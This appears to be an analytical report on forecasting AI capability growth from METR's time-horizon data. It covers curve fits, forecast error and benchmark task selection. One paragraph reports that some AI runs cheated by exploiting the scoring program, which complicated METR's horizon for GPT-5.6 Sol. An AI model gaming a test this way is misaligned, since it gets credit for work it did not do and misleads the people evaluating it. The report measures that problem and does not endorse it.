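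A fixed set of S-curves therefore produces growth that keeps slowing down rather than a steady exponential. On a logarithmic chart, the line would flatten from the first inflection onwards, but METR's series has become steeper. A new component has to start growing whenever an old one levels off just to keep the line straight, and new ones have to arrive faster or grow faster to make it steeper. This part of the argument holds even though the fitted curves failed, but it assumes that components multiply, which Ge and colleagues say still needs a lot of work to validate.

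A forecaster who extends the exponential is therefore betting that new sources of progress will keep arriving, whether or not she can name them. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts, for example, that growth of about tenfold a year will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power, because spending on it can then no longer grow much faster than the total. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so this slowdown had not yet appeared.

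### Curves that agree about the past

Jonas Moss tested several curve shapes in the same way in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis of the TH1.1 data. Moss used an item-response model in which the ability of AI systems follows a chosen curve over time. This estimates the systems' abilities and the trend together, instead of estimating each system's horizon first and then fitting a line through the results. If ability rises in a straight line, the horizon again grows exponentially.

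Moss tried a straight line, a quadratic curve that accelerates, a power law that can speed up or slow down, and an S-curve with a ceiling on ability. All four fitted about equally well. On a standard estimate of how well a model predicts results left out of the fit, they differed by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate. The forecasts for a 50% horizon were far apart:

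| Ability over time | One working month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

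The three curves without a ceiling give central dates that differ by ten months for a month-long horizon and by two and a half years for the much more distant one. Even for the month-long horizon, the S-curve gives a different date from all three. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the estimate of that date hardly moved from the model's initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The true uncertainty is larger still, because Moss treats the human times as exactly known.

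The fitted power law grows faster than an exponential, but this doesn't rule out a slowdown, because an S-curve can also accelerate before it flattens. That is probably why the S-curve fits just as well. The starting date also affects the fit. When Moss added METR's older models, a kink appeared that no single smooth curve followed well. In a reply, Korenblit fitted two straight lines that met in early 2024, the second more than seven times as steep as the first. They fit only slightly better than one straight line, and Korenblit described the result as leaning towards two lines but "not a clear win".

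Moss's other claim, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, has weaker support. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so a system that succeeds 80% of the time on a typical one-hour task succeeds less often on a randomly chosen one. In the comments, METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects this variation because they fit it to all tasks of each length together, and Moss withdrew that part of the explanation. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. Even with Moss's figures, the correction delays a month-long 80% horizon by 20 months if growth is exponential and by about a year on the two accelerating curves. The choice of curve changes these dates at least as much as this large disagreement about today's level does.

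### The argument from an infinite horizon

The case for faster-than-exponential growth is partly logical. Suppose a future system can do every task a skilled person can do, however long the task takes. Its success rate doesn't fall to one half at any task length, so its 50% horizon is infinite. An exponential is finite at every date, so if anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential.

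The acceleration could begin well before then, because later doublings may require fewer new skills and so take less time. Someone who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year one, whereas going from a one-minute task to a day-long one requires planning, checking one's work and recovering from mistakes.

METR's note on the limits of time horizons calls the logical argument good, but warns that forecasts depend heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. In the AI Futures Project's timelines model, changing only that rate moves the predicted arrival of the first automated coder, an AI that could take over programming, from 2028 to 2050.

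The arithmetic explains this sensitivity. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. If each takes 5% less, they need 80 months, and at 2% they need 200 months, nearly 17 years. But after two years at 2%, the doubling time would have shortened by only about a tenth, which is less than the uncertainty in Moss's estimate of 3.7 to 5.1 months. The failure of a hyperbola to fit in METR's comparison doesn't count against such gentle acceleration either, because each doubling in the simplest hyperbola takes half as long as the last.

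Oddly, the date at which the formula gives an infinite horizon also depends only on the length of the next doubling and the rate at which doublings shorten. A system with a one-minute horizon and a system with a one-month horizon would both reach an infinite horizon after 40 months. It is hard to see why the current horizon should make no difference.

The logical argument also assumes that a human-level system would succeed at tasks of any length, but people don't. METR's contractors failed in about half of their attempts at the longer tasks, so a system exactly as able as they are would have a finite horizon. An alternative is to find the task length at which a system's success rate equals people's. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* applies such a measure to Claude Opus 4.5 and gets the 444 billion minutes of its title, or about 845,000 years. The same measure gives 35.9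 minutes if well-motivated people could do twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks, so an infinite horizon may depend more on the choice of human baseline than on the system's ability.

The best-known criticism of this kind of curve is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which the pseudonymous writer titotal published in June 2025. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic reply, much of the critique targets the "unjustified weirdness" of the faster-than-exponential curve behind the AI 2027 forecast. Its author had already set the probability of such growth close to zero when trying out the forecast's code. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project admitted a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticism.

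Recent measurements haven't settled the dispute. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against AI 2027's curve, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. In November, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was still only 27 minutes. But the METR chart that Naam reproduces shows four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, only a few months late. A faster exponential would explain that about as well as a curve heading for infinity. AI speeding up AI research could also cause real acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

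### Why the newest points are the least reliable

A bend in either direction would show first in the newest points, which METR measures least precisely. Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, only five take people 16 hours or more. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, or repeating the whole analysis on many random resamples of the tasks. When a system solves most of the long tasks, its estimated horizon depends on the few it fails. Some resamples contain hardly any of those, which makes the upper end of the interval much higher. For Opus 4.5, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's note, the author wrote that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

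The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the rate reported in November. GPT-5's estimate six months earlier was three hours, so the central estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of three months. The lower end of the interval implies eight months and the upper end about six weeks, so the results for these two models are compatible with a slowdown, a steady trend or a sharp acceleration.

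David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artifact. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, overlap substantially, although the later model was plainly better. The trend shows up over several years, but not over shorter periods. (Errors in comparisons between models are somewhat smaller than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.)

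Adding more models won't remove errors that affect all the recent ones in the same direction. The human times for long tasks could be one source of such errors, because most of those times are estimates. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if they are systematically too long or too short, METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. The slope since 2019 is much less sensitive to these errors, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, and even a twofold error in the longest times changes the slope little. Nguyen and Fithian found an easy stretch of the scale below 30 minutes, which may also account for part of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models.

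Analysis choices matter more as the suite saturates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the example of the March correction, which lowered recent horizons more than older ones and so made the curve less steep. METR estimates that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by another 10–15%.

Targeted training could also distort the curve. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of a few hours in METR's original suite and notes that public descriptions reveal their topics. Many involve cybersecurity contests, so a developer could lengthen a model's horizon considerably by training it on similar contests, without making it much better at other work.

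Cheating is harder to deal with than random noise because every way of scoring it has a drawback. If a run that exploited the scoring program counts as a success, the system gets credit for work it didn't do. Counting the run as a failure may underrate a system that could have done the task honestly, and leaving it out makes a small sample smaller. With six runs on each of five very long tasks, a few such decisions can change the result a lot. METR gave three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating.

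METR's new suite, TH2, addresses the shortage by adding longer tasks, which should give leading systems more to fail at. But the lengths of the added tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America. A commenter on Moss's post recalled hearing that, for some METR tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Errors of that size largely average out over many tasks if they are independent, but a shared tendency to overestimate long tasks would look just like acceleration. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their update.

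The update rules out the early plateaus. If leading systems now manage tasks that take people a working week, horizons didn't level off at three and a half hours or at 30 hours. But the update doesn't rule out a plateau at one working month, because at 40 hours an S-curve with that ceiling would be only 24% below the exponential, well within the margin of error for a single model.

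## How well have fitted trends predicted later results?

Forecasters can check how earlier extrapolations turned out, although past results can't show which curve AI progress will follow. Extrapolations of AI progress go back only a few years, but researchers have used decades of data on older technologies to measure how quickly trend forecasts go wrong.

### Trend forecasts for other technologies

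In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for forecasting the costs of technologies. They used yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar power, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data before a chosen past year and comparing its forecasts for later years with the real costs.

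Nagy and colleagues compared formulas for forecasting the cost of technologies. In a general form of Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. In Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining formulas, so some technologies are much harder to forecast than others.

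The two laws forecast about equally well because production usually grew exponentially too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of time and effort. The same problem arises in AI. METR's 2025 paper cites an estimate that the computing power used in AI training doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, and time horizons may have grown largely because developers kept spending more. If spending slows, a trend fitted to dates will overshoot.

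Forecasting from inputs instead of dates may not help much, though. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that Wright's law only slightly outperformed Moore's. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived how large an error to expect from an extrapolated trend. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so each one affects the cost in every later year.

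Suppose the shocks have a standard deviation of K, and a forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes. Her forecast for τ years ahead has two sources of error:

- **Future shocks.** Each of the next τ years adds K² to the variance of the error, which makes τK² in total.
- **The estimated drift.** An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by τ, and this multiplies the variance by τ², which makes τ²K²/m.

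Adding the two gives the formula:

variance of the error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

Having to estimate K from a short series makes the expected error larger still, but by the same factor at every distance. Here is the formula for a forecaster who has six yearly changes to work with (m = 6):

| Years ahead (τ) | Future shocks (τ) | Estimated drift (τ²/6) | Sum | Standard error, compared with one year ahead |
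|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 5.6 |

Forecasting three years ahead instead of one roughly doubles the standard error. At six years, when the forecast period is as long as the period covered by the data, error in the fitted slope and later events contribute equally to the uncertainty. Beyond six years, the slope error contributes more.

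Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They used only five yearly changes for each forecast, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. A version of the formula that allows for this matched the errors well. With m = 6, the standard error in that version is about 2.5 times as large three years ahead as one year ahead.

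The forecasts showed no clear bias towards optimism or pessimism up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend, although few series were long enough to test this.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. METR's original time-horizon trend, a 3.3-fold rise each year, is faster than that of any of the 53 technologies, the fastest of which, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to the relation between speed of improvement and noise. If those curves also hold at METR's speed, a forecast based on six years of data would typically miss by a factor of 1.9 to 2.7 after one year and 3.4 to 7 after three. This estimate is a rough guide at best, because making it requires extending the curves beyond their data and assuming that time horizons behave like the costs of chips and chemicals.

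### METR's 2025 line against the results of 2026

METR published its trend line in March 2025, with a doubling time of seven months. The paper also noted that growth might have accelerated in 2024, and a line fitted only to models from 2024 onwards doubled about every four months. Suppose both lines start at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 50 minutes in February 2025:

| Model | Released | Seven-month line | Four-month line | Measured |
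|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.5 hours | 2.4 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.7 hours | 6.7 hours | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 5.5 hours | 22 hours | about a working week |

The seven-month line underestimated every result, and by September 2026 it was too low by a factor of about seven. The four-month line was close for the first two models, then too low by a factor of just under two. After one year, the seven-month line had underestimated Opus 4.6 by a factor of 4.4. That error is larger than the typical one estimated from older technologies, but not astonishingly so.

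The lower half of the table is less certain than the upper half. The change of suite raised GPT-5's estimate, and if it raised Opus 4.6's by as much, the corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 would be about nine hours, still above both lines. The wide 95% interval for Opus 4.6 includes the four-month line but not the seven-month one. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand, from Faisal, and is based on the new suite from Kinniment and colleagues, which has a different mix of tasks. Farmer and Lafond had a similar problem with television sets, which improved so much that prices from different decades aren't prices for the same product.

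METR warns that its time-horizon chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models. In early September 2026, the chart had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A forecast of the best system's horizon at a given date can therefore look too high if METR hasn't measured that system.

Both lines start from the same model and assume exponential growth, so they differ only because the forecaster estimated their slopes from different years. The ratio between the two forecasts doubles about every nine months. The four-month line reaches a horizon of one working month in September 2027, more than a year before the range in METR's paper begins.

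Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the fitting window from 4 years to 16, because most technologies kept improving at roughly the same rate. Fitting only the latest results has also produced a poor forecast for AI. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, horizons rose from 1 hour 32 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes, a doubling time of nearly nine months. Extending that trend to February 2026 gives a little over three hours, a quarter of what METR measured for Opus 4.6.

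Neither always using all the data nor always using the newest data would have worked. In March 2025, the recent arrival of reasoning models gave forecasters one reason to prefer the line from 2024, but its steeper slope was based on few models.

### Scores on other benchmarks

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), Owen tested forecasts of benchmark scores based on a model's training computing power instead of its date. When he predicted the results of models trained with ten times as much computing power, his average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. Errors on single tasks partly cancel in an average, so the combined score is easier to forecast than the score on a single task.

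Fitting a trend requires past results, which benchmarks often lack. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores of June 2022 on two recent tests. They expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 57.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the best scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. MATH was only a few months old when the contest began, so the forecasters had almost no trend to follow.

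Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A forecaster who waits a year for a trend to appear may have only a year left to test it. They also find that the field lacks resolved forecasts (those whose outcomes are known). Without many of these, nobody can tell whether forecasters who call something 80% likely are right about 80% of the time.

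### Trend lines and expert judgment

Experts often adjust a fitted trend for factors it omits. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such forecast, which Cotra changed her mind about seven weeks later. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the growth rate since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up recently, and gave a range of 15 to 40 hours, with a 20% chance of a result on either side.

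Then METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, didn't take the number literally, but she looked at the individual results. The suite had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The horizon reported in November, one working week, is at the top of her January range and far below her new guess. Even if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months after GPT-6 Astra, they would reach only about 80 hours by the end of December. Her first adjustment was more accurate than the long-run trend but still too low. In her second, she may have overreacted to one noisy measurement. A four-month doubling time starting from Opus 4.5 would have given about 46 hours, closer to the November result than either of her guesses.

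Scoring the second guess also depends on which tasks count. Cotra made it about the kind of software task in METR's suite. She thought that by March agents already had horizons above 100 hours on a few extremely well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions). She also suspects that the measure may break down at this length. A month-long project is usually easier to divide into separate pieces than a day-long one, so a team of agents that can each handle 80-hour tasks might complete much larger projects together. This may make longer forecasts harder to score, even if METR has enough long tasks.

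METR spent August to October examining Anthropic's internal data and found that progress at the company has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed. A straight line through the earlier scores would therefore have predicted only about half of the later gain. This finding also surprised experts. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected progress to accelerate substantially, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

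This result also depends on the choice of data. Zvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview; the case for acceleration is clearer when unreleased models are included. Infobae reports that METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

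### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is harder to grade because it predicted several quantities, which have progressed at different rates. Judged by Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon, the scenario's timeline was only a few months early.

Zvi compares the scenario with METR's study of Anthropic and concludes that the speed of progress doubled several months earlier than the scenario projected. By contrast, Naam looks at how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work and concludes that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of research tasks that AI systems can handle.

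These verdicts are compatible because they concern different things. The horizon curve is the easiest to check, since METR measured the predicted quantity directly. It is also the least informative about the scenario's main claim, that AI systems will take over AI research and then surpass people generally. An accurate curve shows that the AI Futures Project correctly judged progress on the kind of task METR measures.

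### The trends that people remember

Moore's law is famous because it lasted for decades. Trends that stopped after five years don't get called laws and are harder to find, so a forecaster who argues from famous examples will overestimate how often trends continue.

Even careful studies have some of this bias. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their improvement over the whole period wasn't statistically significant. These included crude oil, refined sugar, maize and nuclear power, whose cost rose. The choice was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster at the start of those series couldn't have known which ones to drop. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data, which a product that failed early probably wouldn't have left.

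Farmer and Lafond's paper also contains an extrapolation that has failed. They noted that if solar energy kept growing at its historical rate, it could supply 20% of energy consumption by 2027. Solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the energy think tank Ember, and electricity is only part of energy use. Farmer and Lafond warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential.

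Expert judgment isn't necessarily more accurate than a fitted trend. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that *MIT Technology Review* did poorly at predicting breakthrough technologies. The paper suggests watching for components that improve rapidly for decades, as integrated circuits did. But integrated circuits are a success story, so the advice would need testing on components that improved quickly for a few years and then stopped.

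This problem applies only partly to METR's chart. People may have paid attention to it in March 2025 because the earlier models fell so close to a straight line, which makes those models weak evidence that such trends last. But the later models came out after METR had published the line, so nobody could have chosen the trend for fitting them. They provide about 20 months of fair testing, during which growth continued at a faster rate than the original slope.

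Most of the scored AI forecasts were too low as well, including those from Steinhardt's 2021 contest, Cotra's January forecast and the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data. These misses are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than their number suggests, because all the forecasts except those from the 2021 contest cover almost the same months and depend on the same few models. One burst of progress could explain most of the misses, so a permanent upward correction to future forecasts would be based on very few independent errors.

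### Forecasts of the same thing

Nearly all of these forecasts predicted a later result on the same test or a similar one. They support extending a benchmark trend by a year or two for the same kind of task, with wide error margins, but provide very little evidence about other kinds.

Extending a trend to other tasks requires separate evidence, as forecasts for solar power show. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of price changes for solar modules to forecast module prices up to 2030, with a probability for each price level. They didn't forecast the full cost of solar electricity, because that also depends on installation, interest rates, local sunshine and eventually storage, and they had no consistent data on the costs beyond the modules.

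## What does a change of tasks do to a trend?

Applying a benchmark trend to other work can change both the height of the curve and its slope. A forecaster can correct for this only if the benchmark contains the kinds of task that make up the other work. The average success rate on any collection of tasks is a weighted sum:

S(d) = p₁ · s₁(d) + p₂ · s₂(d) + … + pₙ · sₙ(d)

Here s₁(d) is the success rate at date d on the first kind of task, p₁ is that kind's share of the collection, and so on. The target distribution may have different shares from the benchmark, and it may include kinds of task that the benchmark leaves out.

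### A different mix of the same tasks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark has 75 tasks in writing short programs and 25 in debugging large ones. A certain job has the opposite proportions:

| | Share of benchmark | Share of job | Success at the start | Success a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | 75% | 25% | 40% | 80% |
| Debugging large programs | 25% | 75% | 20% | 30% |
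| Average on the benchmark | | | 35% | 67.5% |
| Average on the job | | | 25% | 42.5% |

The benchmark score rises by 32.5 points and the job score by 17.5, although the same systems produced both. A forecaster who has separate results for each kind of task can weight each kind by its share of the job rather than its share of the benchmark, which statisticians call reweighting. If she has those results for every date, this corrects the slope as well as the level.

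Reweighting makes the estimate noisier because most of the weight falls on a few tasks. If qₖ is the share of kind k in the job and nₖ is the number of benchmark tasks of that kind, the reweighted estimate is about as noisy as one from 1 / Σ(qₖ² / nₖ) equally weighted tasks. In this example, the 100 tasks give an estimate about as noisy as one from 43 equally weighted tasks.

METR's series shows how much the mix of tasks can affect a trend. When METR moved to the larger suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, so the mix may not account for the whole difference.

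The mix of tasks can also change while a company is measuring its own progress. OpenAI reported success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing serving code. Staff who divided their requests 60/20/20 among these tasks would see 59% success, while a 20/20/60 split would yield 38%. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, relays OpenAI's warning that employees may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The reported gains are too large if employees learned to pick suitable tasks, and too small if they became more ambitious.

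Reweighting also assumes that tasks of the same kind are equally hard in the benchmark and in real work. But debugging a program in a sealed test environment may be easier than debugging one at a company where colleagues know much of the relevant information but haven't written it down.

### Tasks the benchmark never sampled

Now suppose the job is 50% short programs, 30% debugging and 20% agreeing with customers on what the software should do, and the benchmark has no tasks of the last kind. At the start of the year, the two kinds it does include contribute 26 percentage points to the success rate on the job. A year later, they contribute 49. The customer work could add anywhere from zero to 20 points at either time, so the success rate is between 26% and 46% at the start and between 49% and 69% at the end. It may therefore have risen by as little as three points or as much as 43.

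No choice of weights narrows this range, because there are no results to weight. Adding a thousand more programming tasks wouldn't narrow it either.

The range gets even wider if the tasks depend on one another. If every project starts with an agreement about what to build, a system that can't reach one completes no projects however well it programs, even though only a fifth of the tasks involve reaching agreement.

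Forecasters usually fill such a gap by assuming that abilities rise together. For example, a reply to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that AGI within a few years would become much more plausible if AI systems could complete self-contained, month-long software tasks like those a smart intern might do in the first month. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on how closely programming skill correlates with other skills, which a programming benchmark can't measure.

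### Level gaps and growth gaps

Suppose the leading systems have a 50% time horizon of 40 hours on a benchmark but 24 minutes on the target tasks. The level gap is 100-fold, or 6.6 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, the horizon on the target tasks will reach 40 hours after about 27 months and stay 27 months behind the benchmark horizon.

If the target tasks double only every eight months, reaching 40 hours takes about 53 months. By then the benchmark has gone through 13 more doublings, so the gap has grown from 100-fold to 10,000-fold. In general, the gap after t months, counted in doublings, is

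gap(t) = G + t · (1/B − 1/T)

where G is today's gap, and B and T are the doubling times in months on the benchmark and on the target tasks. Without a growth gap, B equals T and the gap stays at G.

| | Target doubles every 4 months | Target doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Target tasks reach 40 hours | 27 months | 53 months |
| Target tasks reach a working month (167 hours) | 35 months | 70 months |
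| Delay behind the benchmark at a working month | 27 months | 61 months |

Long-range forecasts are much more sensitive to the growth rate than to the starting level. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a revised version of METR's paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A one-month horizon was eight doublings away, which would take 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years, but making each doubling take twice as long would add another 4.8.

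Differences in growth rate are also harder to measure than differences in level. A single good study can reveal a 100-fold difference in level, but a difference in growth rate takes time to show. If one series doubles every four months and the other every eight, the ratio between them takes eight months to double, and a factor of two is about the usual margin of error for a single model. If the doubling times are four and five months, the ratio takes 20 months to double.

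Counting a level gap in doublings also has a drawback, because some doublings are harder than others. A tenfold gap may close quickly if it lies in the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found below 30 minutes. An alternative is to measure the delay directly, as the time since systems reached on the benchmark the level they have now reached on the target tasks. Interpolating between GPT-4 and o1 puts the 24-minute mark in METR's series around the middle of 2024. If the best systems of September 2026 manage a working week on the benchmark and 24 minutes on the target tasks, the target tasks are a little over two years behind. This delay does not predict how long catching up will take.

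### Which tasks become benchmarks

METR can only use tasks that are self-contained, so that a hired programmer and an AI system can both start from the instructions and files provided. Each task must also be cheap enough to repeat many times, and a program must be able to score the result. These requirements tend to exclude work that depends on knowing an organisation, takes months or requires judgment.

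The cost of human attempts is enough to keep many tasks out of a benchmark. METR's original suite used 2,529 hours of human attempts. Getting three people to complete one month-long task would take about 500 hours, a fifth of that total, even if nobody failed. Kwa and colleagues say they included few tasks that a single mistake would ruin, partly because human attempts at such tasks would be more expensive. The suite's environments also rarely change unless the system acts on them, whereas a real project may change while someone is working on it.

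Automatic scoring restricts the form of an answer, which leaves less room for open-ended work and sensible value judgments. Naam calls this a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks, even within computer science. Lee points out that in real workplaces it may be unclear which task needs doing, the goals may change during the work, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

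The way some benchmarks choose their questions also makes progress look faster. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, filtered their questions against the best language models of the time. If a test keeps only questions that current models fail, those models score close to zero by design, and the next model can gain a lot without being much better in general. METR tried to avoid this. Its staff wrote the shortest tasks without seeing any AI results on them, and most of the longer tasks were designed to be realistic rather than as hard as possible.

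If AI systems improved equally fast at everything, choosing easily checked tasks would affect only the measured level of ability, not its growth rate. But METR's tasks are also the kind on which reinforcement learning works best, as Toby Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), so ability may grow faster on them than on other tasks. Training is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where it may not become clear for a long time whether the choice was good.

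Kwa and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents, with rewards for successful outcomes, may explain the faster growth since 2024. If so, this recent growth is the part of the trend least likely to carry over to work that isn't scored by a program. METR raises a similar concern about its study of Anthropic. According to Infobae, it warns that the company's index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

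The growth gap may also not be large, because training on checkable tasks can build skills that are useful elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues classified why runs by an early GPT-4 and by o1 failed. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Noticing that an approach has failed and trying another should help with almost any long task.

Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, often by submitting an answer without checking it, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. The comparison is imperfect because o1 failed on harder tasks. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required guessing a hidden function while using queries sparingly. All the models also had trouble judging their own solutions when they had no tests to run, a weakness that probably matters more in work that nobody can score automatically.

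### Contamination and tuning to the test

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or solutions appear in a model's training data. The model may then remember an answer it couldn't have worked out. Witkin reports METR's estimate that 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST families in the original suite. Eleven of those consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consisted of tasks that were public without their solutions. METR keeps most task contents private, but this doesn't prevent contamination when a task came from a public source.

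Witkin argues that memorisation would inflate some results and not others, making the whole series hard to interpret. But memorisation can't explain a long exponential. In an extreme case, where a model has memorised a third of the tasks at every length, its measured success rate is 50% on tasks where its real ability gives it only a 25% chance. If success falls with length about as steeply as in METR's 2025 results, those tasks are 1.8 doublings longer than its true horizon, so its measured horizon is about 3.6 times too long.

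That error is serious, equal to seven months of progress at a four-month doubling time, but it stops growing once models have memorised all the public tasks. Until then, it makes the trend look steeper than it is. If memorisation went from nothing to a third of the tasks over two years, a true doubling time of four months would look like about three.

Tuning to the test is harder to limit, because it produces real skill. Developers can write artificial practice problems or buy them from data companies, according to *How to game the METR plot*. They could do this without intending to raise their scores on METR's chart. Many of the HCAST tasks that take a few hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering problems, and OpenAI has openly aimed to improve at both, according to the post.

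Testing a model on new tasks of the same kind can reveal contamination, because the answers didn't exist when the model was trained. It won't reveal tuning, because a model trained on hundreds of cybersecurity contests will do well on a new one. Revealing tuning requires tasks that developers haven't trained for, which become harder to find as training covers more kinds of work.

### METR's test on messier tasks

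METR used its own task suite to check whether the differences from real work matter. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that they expected to make real work harder, such as a limited resource, a novel situation, a changing environment or a need for real-time coordination. They gave each task of a minute or longer a "messiness" score from 0 to 16, equal to the number of these properties it had.

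METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length. Each additional point of messiness went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than task length alone predicted. But success rose at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, and the messier half showed no sign of a plateau.

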